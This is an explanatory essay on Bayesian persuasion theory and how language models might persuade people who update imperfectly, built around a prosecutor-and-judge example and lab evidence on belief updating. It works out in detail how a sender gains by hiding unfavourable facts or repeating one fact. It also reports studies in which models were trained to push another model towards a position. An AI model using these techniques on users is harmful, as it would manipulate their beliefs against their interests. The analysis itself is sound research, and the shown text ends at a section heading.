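# How language models persuade people who do not update like Bayesians

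## What does persuasion theory predict when the receiver follows Bayes' rule?

Economists use "persuasion" to mean changing what people do by changing what they believe, rather than by paying or threatening them. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) cites earlier evidence that language models are good at this, from work on vaccination messages, property listings and conversations about elections.

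A person who changes her mind after talking to a chatbot may have learned something, or the chatbot may have benefited from a mistake in how she weighs what she hears. Telling these apart requires a benchmark, and economic theory provides one by working out how far a persuader could move someone who makes no mistakes. That is further than most people would guess, though it depends heavily on what the persuader can promise or prove.

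### Bayes' rule and the prosecutor

In persuasion theory, a sender wants a receiver to act or believe a certain way and chooses what to communicate to her. The receiver hears the message, forms a belief and acts. The state is the fact she needs to know but doesn't, such as whether a defendant is guilty. Her prior is the probability she gives each state before the message, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards.

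Bayes' rule says how to get from one to the other. With two states, A and B, it is easiest in odds:

$$\frac{P(A\mid m)}{P(B\mid m)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(m\mid A)}{P(m\mid B)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times likelier the message *m* is in state A than in state B. Prior odds of 3 to 7 and a message twice as likely under A give posterior odds of 6 to 7, or a probability of about 46%. A message that is equally likely in both states should not change her belief, however eloquent it is. If the wording changes her belief anyway, that is framing, which *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) models as a shift in the prior. To use Bayes' rule, she therefore has to know the sender's signalling scheme, the rule that sets how likely he is to send each message in each state.

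In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) use the example of a prosecutor (the sender) trying to persuade a judge (the receiver). Both start with a prior probability of guilt of 0.3. The judge wants the right verdict and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts whenever her posterior probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the model assumes she convicts.) The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He designs the investigation by choosing which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

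If the investigation reveals nothing, the prosecutor gets no convictions, because guilt is less likely than innocence. If it always reveals the truth, he convicts only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. He does better with an investigation that sometimes errs in his favour. The judge starts at odds of 3 to 7 for guilt and needs even odds to convict, so a "guilty" result has to be at least 7/3 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. The prosecutor can achieve this with an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones.

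Among 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones get the "guilty" result. The judge convicts these 60 people, half of them wrongly. She knows this, and she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She convicts anyway because a defendant with a "guilty" result is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so convicting is as likely to be right as acquitting. The other 40 defendants are certainly innocent, and she acquits them.

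### Where the 60% comes from

Before the result arrives, the judge expects her belief in guilt to be 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The average is 0.3, her prior. The average equals the prior under any scheme, because the guilty cases behind each message add up to all the guilty cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this requirement Bayes plausibility and show that it is the only constraint, so some scheme can produce any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior.

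The limit follows in two lines. Let the prior be *p*, the threshold for action *t*, with *p* below *t*, and let the receiver reach the threshold with probability *q*. Those messages contribute at least *qt* to the average posterior and the others contribute at least zero, so *qt* ≤ *p*, and

$$q\le \frac{p}{t}=\frac{0.3}{0.5}=0.6$$

If the prior probability of guilt is 0.3, a judge who convicts only when she thinks guilt is at least 90% likely will convict at most a third of the time. The prosecutor reaches that limit only if she is certain of innocence whenever she acquits and puts the probability of guilt at exactly 90% whenever she convicts.

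Most senders have more complicated aims than a yes or a no. Write $\hat v(\mu)$ for the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief $\mu$, and $\tau(\mu)$ for the probability that a scheme leaves her there. The best he can do from a prior $\mu_0$ is

$$V(\mu_0)=\max_{\tau}\sum_{\mu}\tau(\mu)\,\hat v(\mu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{\mu}\tau(\mu)\,\mu=\mu_0$$

*Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) shows how to find the sender's highest attainable payoff, the Bayesian optimum, on a graph of payoff against the receiver's belief. A straight line joins two points on the graph, one on either side of the prior. Its height at the prior is the sender's average payoff from a scheme that leaves the receiver with one of those two beliefs. The highest such lines trace out the concave closure, which is the lowest concave curve on or above the graph. The prosecutor's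 payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and jumps to 1 at 0.5. The best line runs from the origin to the top of the jump, so the Bayesian optimum is $V(\mu)=2\mu$ for a prior $\mu$ below 0.5, which gives 0.6 at a prior of 0.3.

### What the sender can promise or prove

The 60% rests on commitment. The prosecutor cannot shade or bury a result once he has it, and the judge knows the scheme.

Suppose instead that the prosecutor knows the truth and can say anything, and the judge cannot check it. Economists call this cheap talk, and it wins him no convictions here. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) shows that a sender whose preferences do not depend on the state must expect the same payoff from every message he sends in equilibrium, because otherwise he would always send the better one. Every message must therefore lead to conviction equally often. If that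 rate were above zero, every message would have to leave the judge's probability of guilt at 0.5 or higher, which is impossible because those probabilities must average to the prior of 0.3.

On the graph, the quasiconcave envelope described in *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (2022) replaces the concave closure. It fills in dips between higher stretches but does not raise the rest of the graph. The prosecutor's graph has no dips, so his payoff stays at zero.

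Suppose instead that the prosecutor can either prove guilt when the defendant is guilty or stay silent, but can't fake evidence. He shows proof whenever he has it, so only innocent cases produce silence. The judge therefore infers innocence from silence and convicts 30% of defendants. Her inference matters more when she starts out inclined to convict. At a prior of 0.6, a judge who didn't update on silence would convict everyone, even if the prosecutor never proved guilt.

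Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, also get 30% in a different setup, where the prosecutor can commit but cannot randomise, so each state always produces the same message. They show more generally that, with finitely many states and actions and leaving aside knife-edge preferences, commitment helps a sender exactly when a committed sender would want to randomise. Commitment usually does help, since with two actions and a great many states it is worthless for only about a quarter of possible preferences.

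A sender may be able to get more than 30% from provable facts, even without commitment. Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, study a sender who starts out ignorant, runs tests in private and discloses only the results he likes. The results must be genuine, but he faces no other constraint on what he discloses. He can still often get the full Bayesian optimum.

For example, a prosecutor might always have two tests, each of which flags every guilty defendant and about 24.4% of innocent ones. He shows the judge one positive result if he has any. An innocent defendant gets at least one positive with probability 1 − 0.756², which is again 3/7. Taken at face value, a single positive would put the probability of guilt at 0.64. The judge accounts for the prosecutor's selection, lowers the probability to 0.5, and convicts. Arieli and Stewart's conditions would fail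 in this example if there were any chance that the prosecutor could run no test. A guilty defendant would then sometimes come before the judge with no evidence against him, but the optimal policy convicts every guilty defendant.

However, Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no form of communication can get a sender more from a Bayesian than the payoff with commitment, which is 60% here.

### Which benchmark fits a chatbot?

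When an operator tells a chatbot to argue one side, the reader sees the conversation but not the instruction, let alone a rule that connects the facts to the messages. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Truthful AI Advisors* that cheap talk is the right model for such advisors, since they write after seeing the relevant information and cannot commit to an externally verified policy. This seems right for claims the reader can't check. If she also knows that the chatbot would argue its side regardless of the truth, cheap-talk theory predicts that the chatbot's arguments won't change what she does.

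But readers can check many of a chatbot's claims, and for those the figures for provable facts, from 30% up to 60%, are the better guide. Assuming commitment may also be reasonable. Kamenica's example of a realistic commitment is a school's grading policy, which is public and covers many students, and a chatbot that talks to millions of people could similarly acquire a known record. However, a reader who uses it once has no such record to rely on, and the operator can change its instructions overnight.

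*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) tries to do without prior commitment by having the persuader spell out its information structure during the conversation. The receiver then knows what the scheme is supposed to be, but the persuader can still depart from it, so without some outside check the announcement is more cheap talk. Cheng and You's tests have a similar gap. They start from the theoretical model with commitment, but in their training set-up the sender model learns the true state before it writes, and the receiver model never sees a scheme.

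The theory is therefore safest to use as an upper limit on persuasion, and that limit assumes the receiver understands the sender. Someone who mistakes an assigned advocate for a neutral adviser may apply Bayes' rule correctly but start from a false belief about the sender. Her posteriors then need not average to her prior across the messages she actually gets, so the limit no longer applies.

Language models also don't behave as the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight models in a cheap-talk game in which the sender knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver to guess slightly too high. Their interests partly overlap, so the sender's message should convey some information, but only coarsely. At the largest bias tested, 0.12, the receiver learns only which of two intervals contains the number, even in the most informative equilibrium. The models revealed far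 more. On a scale where 1 means that the message reveals the number completely, they averaged 0.82 to 0.96 across the biases, while the theory allows 0.18 to 0.53. These averages exclude one model that kept breaking the required format. The models mostly stated the number plus their bias, so a receiver who knows the bias can subtract it, and the sender gains nothing by exaggerating. Instructing the models to maximise their own payoff, rather than to be honest, made almost no difference.

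### Why listening cannot hurt a Bayesian on average

The judge is no worse off with the prosecutor's investigation, even though it leads her to convict 30 innocent people. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, she is right about 30 of the 60 people she convicts and all 40 she acquits, which is also 70 correct verdicts, so the prosecutor gets the whole benefit of the information.

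In general, a receiver who follows Bayes' rule does at least as well on average by listening to the messages as by ignoring them. Let $a_0$ be the action she would have taken without any message. After each message she picks the best action given her posterior, so she expects to do at least as well as with $a_0$. Her expected payoff from $a_0$ is linear in her belief, and her posteriors average to her prior, so the payoff from sticking with $a_0$, averaged over the messages, equals her expected payoff without listening.

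The argument assumes that the judge knows the prosecutor's scheme. If she took every accusation as proof, the prosecutor would accuse everybody, and she would be right 30% of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore suggest that limited rationality may be involved if persuasion systematically harms receivers. A single loss does not show limited rationality, because a good decision can still turn out badly.

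### Terms for reading the experiments

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes a message piece by piece, and each piece depends on what it has written so far and on the prompt, which is the text it receives, including instructions, background facts and the conversation so far. Post-training is any later training, and it shapes how the model behaves. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a scoring rule rewards some more than others, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Cheng and You rewarded a small model for moving a second model, which they held fixed, towards a chosen position, and the small model became markedly more persuasive.

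Researchers usually assign participants at random either to meet the persuader or to join a control group that doesn't. The two groups otherwise differ only by chance, so the gap between them estimates the persuader's effect. If average agreement with a claim, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 58 among those who talked to a chatbot and 50 in the control group, the estimated effect is 8 points. This shift is compatible with Bayes' rule because everyone who talked to the chatbot may have heard the same side, and posteriors have to average to the prior only over all the messages a person might have received.

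A confidence interval shows how precise the estimate is. With a thousand people in each group and answers that typically fall about 25 points from the average, the 95% interval runs from roughly 5.8 to 10.2 points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and recalculated the interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect.

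## Which departures from Bayes' rule let a sender gain more than the theory allows?

The prosecutor's 60% is the most he can get from a judge who applies Bayes' rule and knows how he designed the investigation. A judge who makes mistakes may be easier or harder to persuade. At the extremes, a receiver might adopt whatever belief the sender suggests or never change her mind, and both would violate Bayes' rule. Whether the sender gains therefore depends on which mistake the receiver makes, and often also on what she believed beforehand and what the sender wants.

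In the calculations below, the prosecutor knows the judge's bias and, except where he simply hides unfavourable clues, can still commit to a scheme.

### Errors that bend the correct answer

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (De Clippel and Zhang, 2022) studies receivers whose beliefs are a distortion of the correct Bayesian ones. If Bayes' rule gives the posterior $\nu$ after a message, the receiver instead believes $D(\nu)$, where the distortion function $D$ may depend on her prior but not on any other detail of the message. She need not calculate $\nu$, as long as she behaves as if she had calculated it and then distorted it.

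The sender's problem then barely changes. The correct posteriors must still average to the prior, whatever the judge makes of them. Only the payoff attached to each correct posterior is new. If the sender cares only about what the receiver does, his payoff at $\nu$ is now

$$\check v(\nu)=\hat v\big(D(\nu)\big)$$

and the most he can get is the height of the concave closure of $\check v$ at the prior.

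For the prosecutor, the distorted graph is still a step from 0 to 1, but the step moves to $t'$, the correct posterior at which the judge's distorted belief reaches 0.5. The highest conviction rate he can get is then $0.3/t'$, which is 43% if she needs a correct posterior of 0.7 to convict and 75% if she needs only 0.4.

A rule that Grether proposed in 1980, which de Clippel and Zhang call the most common specification of non-Bayesian updating, covers several biases at once:

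$$\text{posterior odds}=(\text{prior odds})^{b}\times(\text{likelihood ratio})^{a}$$

Under Bayes' rule, *a* = *b* = 1. A receiver with *a* below 1 under-reacts to evidence, and one with *a* above 1 over-reacts. A receiver with *b* below 1 gives her prior too little weight, which psychologists call base-rate neglect.

The prosecutor's best investigation still returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for some share *x* of the innocent ones, so a "guilty" result has a likelihood ratio of 1/*x*. The judge convicts if $(3/7)^b(1/x)^a\ge 1$. The largest share he can get away with is therefore $x=(3/7)^{b/a}$, and his conviction rate is

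$$0.3+0.7\left(\tfrac{3}{7}\right)^{b/a}$$

| Judge | *a* | *b* | Innocent defendants with a "guilty" result | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| Under-reacts | 0.5 | 1 | 18% | 43% | 87% |
| Over-reacts | 2 | 1 | 65% | 76% | 54% |
| Neglects the prior | 1 | 0.5 | 65% | 76% | 54% |

To convict, the under-reacting judge needs a result 5.4 times as likely under guilt as under innocence, where a Bayesian needs one only 2.3 times as likely. The prosecutor therefore has to run a more informative investigation to persuade her. If he doesn't know about her bias and runs the original investigation, a "guilty" result raises her belief in the defendant's guilt only to 0.40, so she acquits everyone.

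Over-reaction and base-rate neglect produce the same 76% here, but only because the judge convicts at even odds. If the judge had to be 90% sure, a Bayesian would convict at most 33% of defendants, a judge who neglects her prior 35%, and a judge who over-reacts 45%. Neglecting the prior only moves the judge's starting point a little closer to conviction, whereas over-reaction magnifies the effect of the evidence over the whole distance from the prior to the threshold.

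Base-rate neglect can even hurt the sender. It pulls the receiver's starting point towards even odds, which helps him only if she started out against him. If the prior probability of guilt is 0.6 and the judge convicts once her belief reaches 0.75, a Bayesian judge would convict up to 80% of the time. With *b* = 0.5, she gives less weight to her initial suspicion, and the limit falls to 76%.

The effects of the two exponents can also cancel. A judge with *a* = *b* = 0.5 under-reacts to the evidence and neglects her prior, but if she convicts at even odds, the prosecutor still wins exactly 60% of the time, as with a Bayesian judge. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2025) notes that laboratory studies report both biases, so measuring only one of them in a population tells us little about how persuadable its members are.

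With *b* = 0.5, even an uninformative message moves the judge from 0.30 to 0.40, because processing any message makes her discount her prior. If her threshold were 0.39, an uninformative report would get every defendant convicted, whereas a Bayesian judge would convict at most 77%. De Clippel and Zhang point out that, under rules like this, sending an uninformative message differs from sending nothing, so the sender should compare the concave closure with his payoff from silence. Kobayashi shows that presenting evidence in two steps lets the sender gain still more from a judge who neglects her prior.

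### Which biases have this form?

A bias is a distortion in De Clippel and Zhang's sense if and only if, for a given prior, the receiver's belief depends only on the relative likelihoods of the message in the different states. Her belief must not depend on the message's label, the other messages she might have received, or whether the evidence arrived all at once or in parts.

A good number of familiar biases pass:

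- Conservatism, where her belief lands partway between the prior and the correct posterior.
- A pull towards a favoured belief, including one version of confirmation bias, in which she leans towards whichever state she already thought likelier.
- Motivated updating, where she trades off accuracy against the discomfort of moving away from a belief she likes.
- Grether's rule, for all positive values of *a* and *b*.
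- A prior that differs from the sender's, even if she then updates perfectly. Framing belongs here if it works by shifting the prior.
- Probability weighting, where she updates correctly but treats small probabilities as larger than they are when she acts.

A conservative judge, who moves only part of the way from her prior to the correct posterior, never becomes certain, even when shown proof. Under-reaction in Grether's rule doesn't have this effect, because an infinite likelihood ratio stays infinite when raised to any positive power. If the conservative judge moves half of the way, she needs a correct posterior of 0.7 to convict, and the prosecutor gets a conviction 43% of the time, as before. If she moves less than two-sevenths of the way, even conclusive proof of guilt leaves her below 0.5, so she never convicts.

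Other biases fail the test, including correlation neglect and a version of confirmation bias in which the receiver sometimes misreads a contrary message as a supportive one, so that the same message can lead to two different beliefs. Inattention also fails when how closely she reads depends on the stakes and on everything she might have been told. The general reason, according to *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), is that different combinations of signals can justify the same correct posterior but leave a biased receiver with different beliefs, so no single function *D* can describe her. Concave closures of the kind above then no longer solve the sender's problem.

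A sender facing a Bayesian loses nothing by replacing his messages with bare recommendations, such as "convict". With an over-reacting receiver, this can fail once there are three or more states, even if her distortion is well-behaved. Suppose there are three equally likely suspects, A, B and C, and the receiver has *a* = 2, so she squares the correct probabilities and then rescales them. If she hears that it was A or B with equal probability, she puts A at 1/2, and she does the same if she hears that it was A or C with equal probability. If the sender merges the two messages so that she can't tell which applied, the correct probabilities are 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and C, but she puts A at 2/3. If she needs 60% confidence to charge A, she charges him after the merged message but not after either of the separate ones.

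### Is a biased receiver better or worse for the sender?

De Clippel and Zhang show that a sender who wants the same action in every state always prefers a less conservative receiver, because he can produce in her every pattern of beliefs that he can produce in a more conservative one.

That stops being true when the sender cares about the state. In the paper's example, a manager is deciding whether to launch a venture and, if so, whether Abe or Bob should run it. The venture is equally likely to be good or bad. Abe gathers the information, and if the manager picks him, he gains 1 from a good venture and loses 2 from a bad one. Bob amplifies gains and losses, so the manager prefers him once she is more than 80% confident that the venture is good. Abe therefore has to keep her confidence at 80% or lower, which means letting some bad ventures go ahead. With a Bayesian manager, his best expected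 payoff is 0.25.

If the manager moves only nine-tenths of the way to the correct posterior, Abe can raise the true probability of a good venture to 5/6 before her belief reaches 80%. Fewer bad ventures get through, and his payoff rises to 0.30. Her stubbornness helps him because he can share more of the truth without losing the job.

De Clippel and Zhang generalise this. They consider updating rules that distort beliefs in their sense, with distortion functions that never send two correct posteriors to the same belief, and show that no such rule is better for the sender than another across all persuasion problems. Bayes' rule is one of these rules, so no bias of this kind makes people more manipulable in general. Any claim that one does has to be limited to senders with particular goals.

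The last column of the table shows how often each judge reaches the right verdict. The over-reacting judge is right 54% of the time. She would be right 70% of the time if she ignored the prosecutor, so, unlike a Bayesian, she does worse by listening. The under-reacting judge is right 87% of the time, more often than the Bayesian judge, because the prosecutor has to give her better evidence. De Clippel and Zhang find the same pattern in a market. A firm that controls product information can make a Bayesian customer buy too often, and a moderate bias against the product brings her purchases closer to what is best for her.

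*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) proves that persuasion never hurts a biased receiver on average in its model, where a single number measures the strength of the bias. For the conservative judge, this is because her belief is a mixture of her prior and the correct posterior. If the mixture favours convicting and the prior favours acquitting, the correct posterior must favour convicting too. She therefore changes her verdict only when the correct posterior supports the change, though she may fail to change it when she should. A judge who over-reacts to evidence can change her verdict even when the correct posterior doesn't support it.

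### Selection neglect

When a persuader has many facts and shows only some of them, the receiver reads the facts she sees correctly but misjudges why she is seeing them. The persuader exploits this mistake, which a distortion function can't capture.

Suppose the case has ten independent clues, each of which points the right way with probability 0.6. A clue that points to guilt is then 1.5 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. The prosecutor sees all ten clues and, without fabricating any, shows the judge only those that point to guilt.

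A judge with selection neglect treats the clues she sees as if nobody had selected them. If she sees *k* clues that point to guilt, her odds of guilt are (3/7) × 1.5^*k*. Two clues leave her just short of even odds, so she needs three to convict. Ten clues usually include at least three that point to guilt, with a probability of 98.8% for guilty defendants and 83.3% for innocent ones. She therefore convicts in about 88% of cases (0.3 × 0.988 + 0.7 × 0.833) and reaches the right verdict in only 41% of all cases.

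If a judge knows that there were ten clues and sees *k* pointing to guilt, she can infer that the other 10 − *k* pointed to innocence. Her odds of guilt are then (3/7) × 1.5^(2*k*−10), so she needs to see at least seven clues to convict. That happens for 38% of guilty defendants and 5.5% of innocent ones. She therefore convicts in about 15% of cases and reaches the right verdict in 78% of all cases.

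The Bayesian optimum of 60% lies between the two, though it is a generous benchmark here because it lets the prosecutor design any investigation he likes. If he had only these ten clues but could commit in advance to a rule for reporting them, he could get about 49% from a Bayesian. Selection neglect is worth far more to him than commitment. (The exact percentages are jumpy because clues come in whole numbers. At a prior of 0.31 the face-value judge would need only two clues and would convict 97% of the time, while the other judge would need six and would convict 31% of the time.)

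More evidence widens the gap. With twenty clues, the face-value judge convicts more than 99% of defendants, since three clues against an innocent person are nearly always available. The judge who infers what is missing becomes more accurate as clues accumulate, and her conviction rate approaches 30%, the share of defendants who are guilty. A persuader with many facts to choose from therefore gains most from receivers who don't consider what he left out.

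These judges also show why selection neglect fails de Clippel and Zhang's test. Seven favourable clues with three unfavourable ones hidden justify the same belief, about 0.68, as four favourable clues with none hidden. The face-value judge reaches 0.68 in the second case but 0.88 in the first, so the judge's belief depends on more than the correct one.

The careful judge can protect herself by inference only because she knows that the sender looked at ten clues. Often a receiver doesn't know how much evidence the sender looked at. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) studies a sophisticated receiver in this position and finds that the sender's best strategy is approximately to claim a state, possibly a better one than the truth, and show a large body of data with the mix of results that this state would normally produce. In the clue example, he would show about six clues for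 guilt for every four against. Including some unfavourable clues makes the selection look like a complete record. The receiver knows he may be doing this and discounts what she sees, but she can't fully correct for it, so the reports convey less information than the data behind them. Less information is lost when individual pieces of evidence distinguish the states well.

A receiver who mistakes an advocate for a neutral adviser ends up with the same beliefs as the judge who takes evidence at face value. Kobayashi cites work showing that many non-Bayesian rules produce exactly the beliefs that Bayes' rule would produce from a mistaken belief about where the evidence comes from. We may therefore be unable to tell from a receiver's conclusions alone whether she reasons badly or only misjudges the sender.

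### Correlation neglect

Repetition is the other way to make true facts count for more than they should. Suppose a fact has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the sender presents it to the judge three times, in three wordings or through three witnesses who all heard it from the same person. Her belief should rise from 0.30 to 0.39 the first time and stay there. If she mistakes the repetitions for three independent facts, she multiplies her odds by 1.5³, or 3.375, which raises her belief to 0.59, and she convicts.

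When every message is a copy of the first, this is the same as over-reaction with *a* equal to the number of copies. With *m* copies, the prosecutor does best by returning "guilty" for a share $(3/7)^{1/m}$ of innocent defendants. His conviction rate is then 60% with one report, 76% with two, 83% with three and 94% with ten. As *m* grows, each copy is weaker evidence, but the judge counts it more times, and the conviction rate approaches 100%.

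Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, prove a much stronger result, which they call full manipulation. Whatever belief the sender wants the receiver to hold in each state, even a badly wrong one, enough signals can bring the receiver arbitrarily close to it in every state, with probability approaching one.

Sending copies of a signal is not enough to fool the receiver every time, even if she treats each copy as independent evidence. Suppose states 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the sender wants the receiver to think state 1 is at least 2/3 likely when the truth is 0, and at most 1/3 likely when the truth is 1. With one signal, he can succeed a third of the time. Two copies of a weaker signal raise that to 41%. More copies can never raise it to one half, because a signal that favours state 1 has to occur more often in state 1 than in state 0.

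To do better, the sender makes the signals disagree in a planned way. Suppose there are ten signals, each correct with probability 0.6. In state 1, all ten point to state 1 a third of the time, and exactly four do the rest of the time. Each signal is still correct 60% of the time, since 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.6, so a receiver who checked any one of them against the facts would find nothing wrong. When she sees four signals for state 1 and six against, she treats them as independent and puts the probability of state 1 at about 0.31. The sender does the reverse in state 0, so in either state she favors the wrong one two-thirds of the time.

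Someone who knew how the signals are correlated could always infer the state, because four or ten signals for state 1 can occur only in state 1, and six or none only in state 0. Yet in most cases the receiver ends up believing the opposite of the truth.

The theorem needs strong conditions, and Levy and colleagues describe their analysis as a worst case. The sender commits to the joint pattern of signals and can use as many as he likes. The receiver knows how reliable each signal is on its own but sees no connection between them. These conditions let the sender bring her close to the beliefs he wants, but for him to get close to his highest conceivable payoff, her choices must also respond to her beliefs without too many abrupt jumps. A real reader would presumably notice the repetition eventually, and coordinating signals to disagree in exactly the right proportions would be hard for any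 persuader. But a sender who wants the same belief whatever the truth is, as most advertisers and campaigners do, needs only repetition, and the first two or three repeats already produce much of the effect.

A sender doesn't always gain when receivers treat pieces of evidence separately. Some receivers work out what each piece would imply on its own and then average the answers. Telling such a receiver the same fact three times leaves her belief at 0.39, the correct value. Her beliefs still average to the prior, so de Clippel and Zhang note that a sender who wants the same action in every state gets no more from her than from a Bayesian. Adding an irrelevant point to a strong one halves the strong point's effect on her. A long list of arguments could therefore help or hurt a persuader, depending on whether his audience multiplies or averages the evidence.

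### Receivers who choose only roughly well

Unlike the receivers discussed so far, who act sensibly on a wrong belief, some receivers may form the right belief but act on it carelessly. The prosecutor in the original example is very vulnerable to this because a "guilty" result leaves his judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting. If she acquits when indifferent, he wins no convictions.

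Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, consider a receiver who may take any action whose expected payoff is within some tolerance $\gamma$ of the best, and ask what happens if she always picks the one that is worst for the sender. In their example, no signalling scheme can then give him more than zero. There are two equally likely states. In the first, the receiver gets nothing whatever she does. In the second, she gets 1 from action B and nothing from action A. The sender gets 1 if she chooses A in the first state and nothing otherwise. In the standard theory, he reveals the state, she chooses A when it makes no difference to her, and his expected payoff is 1/2. But B is never worse for her than A, so she can choose B every time, whatever he signals.

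She isn't even making a mistake in this example, since B is a perfectly good choice in both states.

Chen and Lin show that such collapses can't happen if each state has a single best action for the receiver and each action is the single best one in some state. The prosecutor example meets this condition, because convicting is best for the guilty and acquitting for the innocent. The sender's best payoff then stays within

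$$\frac{\gamma}{\mu_{\min}\,\Delta}$$

of the Bayesian optimum in either direction. Here $\mu_{\min}$ is the prior probability of the least likely state, and $\Delta$ is the smallest amount the receiver can lose by choosing wrongly when she knows the state. The sender protects himself by making his messages a little more honest, so that following them is clearly worth her while.

For the judge, $\mu_{\min}$ is 0.3 and $\Delta$ is 1. If she tolerates a loss of up to three percentage points in her chance of a correct verdict, the formula puts the prosecutor's chance of a conviction between 50% and 70%. A direct calculation gives a much narrower range, from about 58% to about 62%. At worst, he has to raise her belief in the defendant's guilt to just above 0.515, and at best, she convicts from 0.485.

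The same result covers small errors in belief. Suppose the judge's posterior may be off by up to 0.05 in either direction. A cautious prosecutor aims for a posterior of 0.55 and gets a conviction 55% of the time. If the error runs in his favour, the judge convicts from 0.45 and he can get 67%. To get close to the 88% or 94% above, a sender needs an error that is large and reliably in his favour.

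The upper limit assumes that the receiver knows the signalling scheme. Chen and Lin also study receivers who don't know it and learn from repeated experience how to respond. They find a case where the sender does much better than the standard theory allows.

### The biases compared

The percentages are for the prosecutor with a prior of 0.3 and a judge who convicts at 0.5, where the Bayesian optimum is 60%.

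| Bias | Effect on the sender | Convictions | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reaction (*a* = 0.5) | Lowers his payoff | 43% | He wants the same action in every state; otherwise a conservative receiver can help him, as with Abe |
| Over-reaction (*a* = 2) | Raises it | 76% | He needs to move her up to a threshold for a single action |
| Base-rate neglect (*b* = 0.5) | Raises or lowers it | 76% | Raises it if her prior is against him; can lower it if her prior already leans his way |
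| Selection neglect, ten clues | Raises it | 88% | She ignores what he left out, and he has plenty of facts to choose from |
| Correlation neglect, three copies | Raises it | 83% | He controls the overlap and she doesn't notice it; approaches 100% with unlimited copies |
| Averaging separate pieces of evidence | None | 60% | He wants the same action in every state |
| Approximate best response, tolerance of 0.03 | Small change either way | 58% to 62% | Each state has a single best action, and each action is the single best one in some state; otherwise he can lose everything |

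## How do people actually update, and what would show that a model exploits it?

The bias sizes in the table are illustrative. Economists have measured actual biases, mostly in laboratory tasks with cards, balls and numbers, where they can calculate what a Bayesian would believe.

### Too much from weak evidence, too little from strong

In the usual experiment, a computer picks one of two decks of cards at random. Participants know what each deck contains, see one card from the chosen deck, and say how likely each deck is to be the one picked. In a 2019 survey of 500 such treatments from 21 papers, the economist Daniel Benjamin found that participants under-reacted to the evidence far more often than they over-reacted.

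Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed a gap in that evidence. Whenever earlier participants saw a single card from a symmetric pair of decks, it pointed to the right deck at least 60% of the time. Augenblick and his co-authors gave 500 people online a much wider range, from cards that were right 50.5% of the time to cards that were right 95.3% of the time. Let *S* be the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong a card really is. On average, participants acted as if its strength were

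$$\hat S=0.88\,S^{0.76}$$

The exponent *a* in Grether's rule therefore depends on the strength of the evidence and isn't a fixed trait of the person. It is above 2 for the weakest cards, 1 for a card that is right 64% of the time, and about two-thirds for the strongest cards.

Augenblick and colleagues' explanation is that people know which conclusion a card supports but have only a rough idea of how much it should change their beliefs. They sensibly adjust their estimate of its strength towards a typical value, which is too high for weak evidence and too low for strong evidence. As this account predicts, the pattern was stronger in people whose answers were erratic, who had done fewer rounds or who scored lower on a short reasoning test.

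In a follow-up with another 500 people that also varied the prior, the estimated exponent *b* was 0.98, which indicates much milder base-rate neglect than the 0.5 in the table. But the design made the prior very easy to see, and readers who have to supply their own prior may well neglect it more.

These numbers make the prosecutor's gain from human error look small. If the judge responds to evidence like the average participant, he can get a conviction 57% of the time, slightly less than the 60% he gets from a Bayesian. If her prior is 0.45, weak evidence is enough to tip her, she overrates it, and he gets 93%, where a Bayesian would give him 90%. (With the estimates for lopsided pairs of decks, the figures are 55% and 96%.)

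The pattern also appears outside card problems. In the same paper, 500 basketball fans read too much into a basket in the first quarter of a game and too little into one in the fourth. Prices in sports betting and stock index options also move too much while the outcome is far off, but not when it is near.

Augenblick and colleagues also replicated Griffin and Tversky's 1992 finding that people react less to several signals than to a single signal of the same total strength. Breaking one strong argument into many weak ones may therefore not make it more persuasive. The signals were separate draws, so the result doesn't show whether people count a repeated fact twice.

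Whether people under-react or over-react to information depends partly on the question they are asked. In the experiments in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022), participants under-reacted when they inferred the underlying state but over-reacted when they forecast future outcomes from the same kind of information. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) proposes a model that predicts over-reaction in complex environments. A conversation with a chatbot is far more complex than a card in an experiment, so the older experiments, which mostly found under-reaction, may be a poor guide to how people respond to chatbots.

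### Missing evidence often doesn't come to mind

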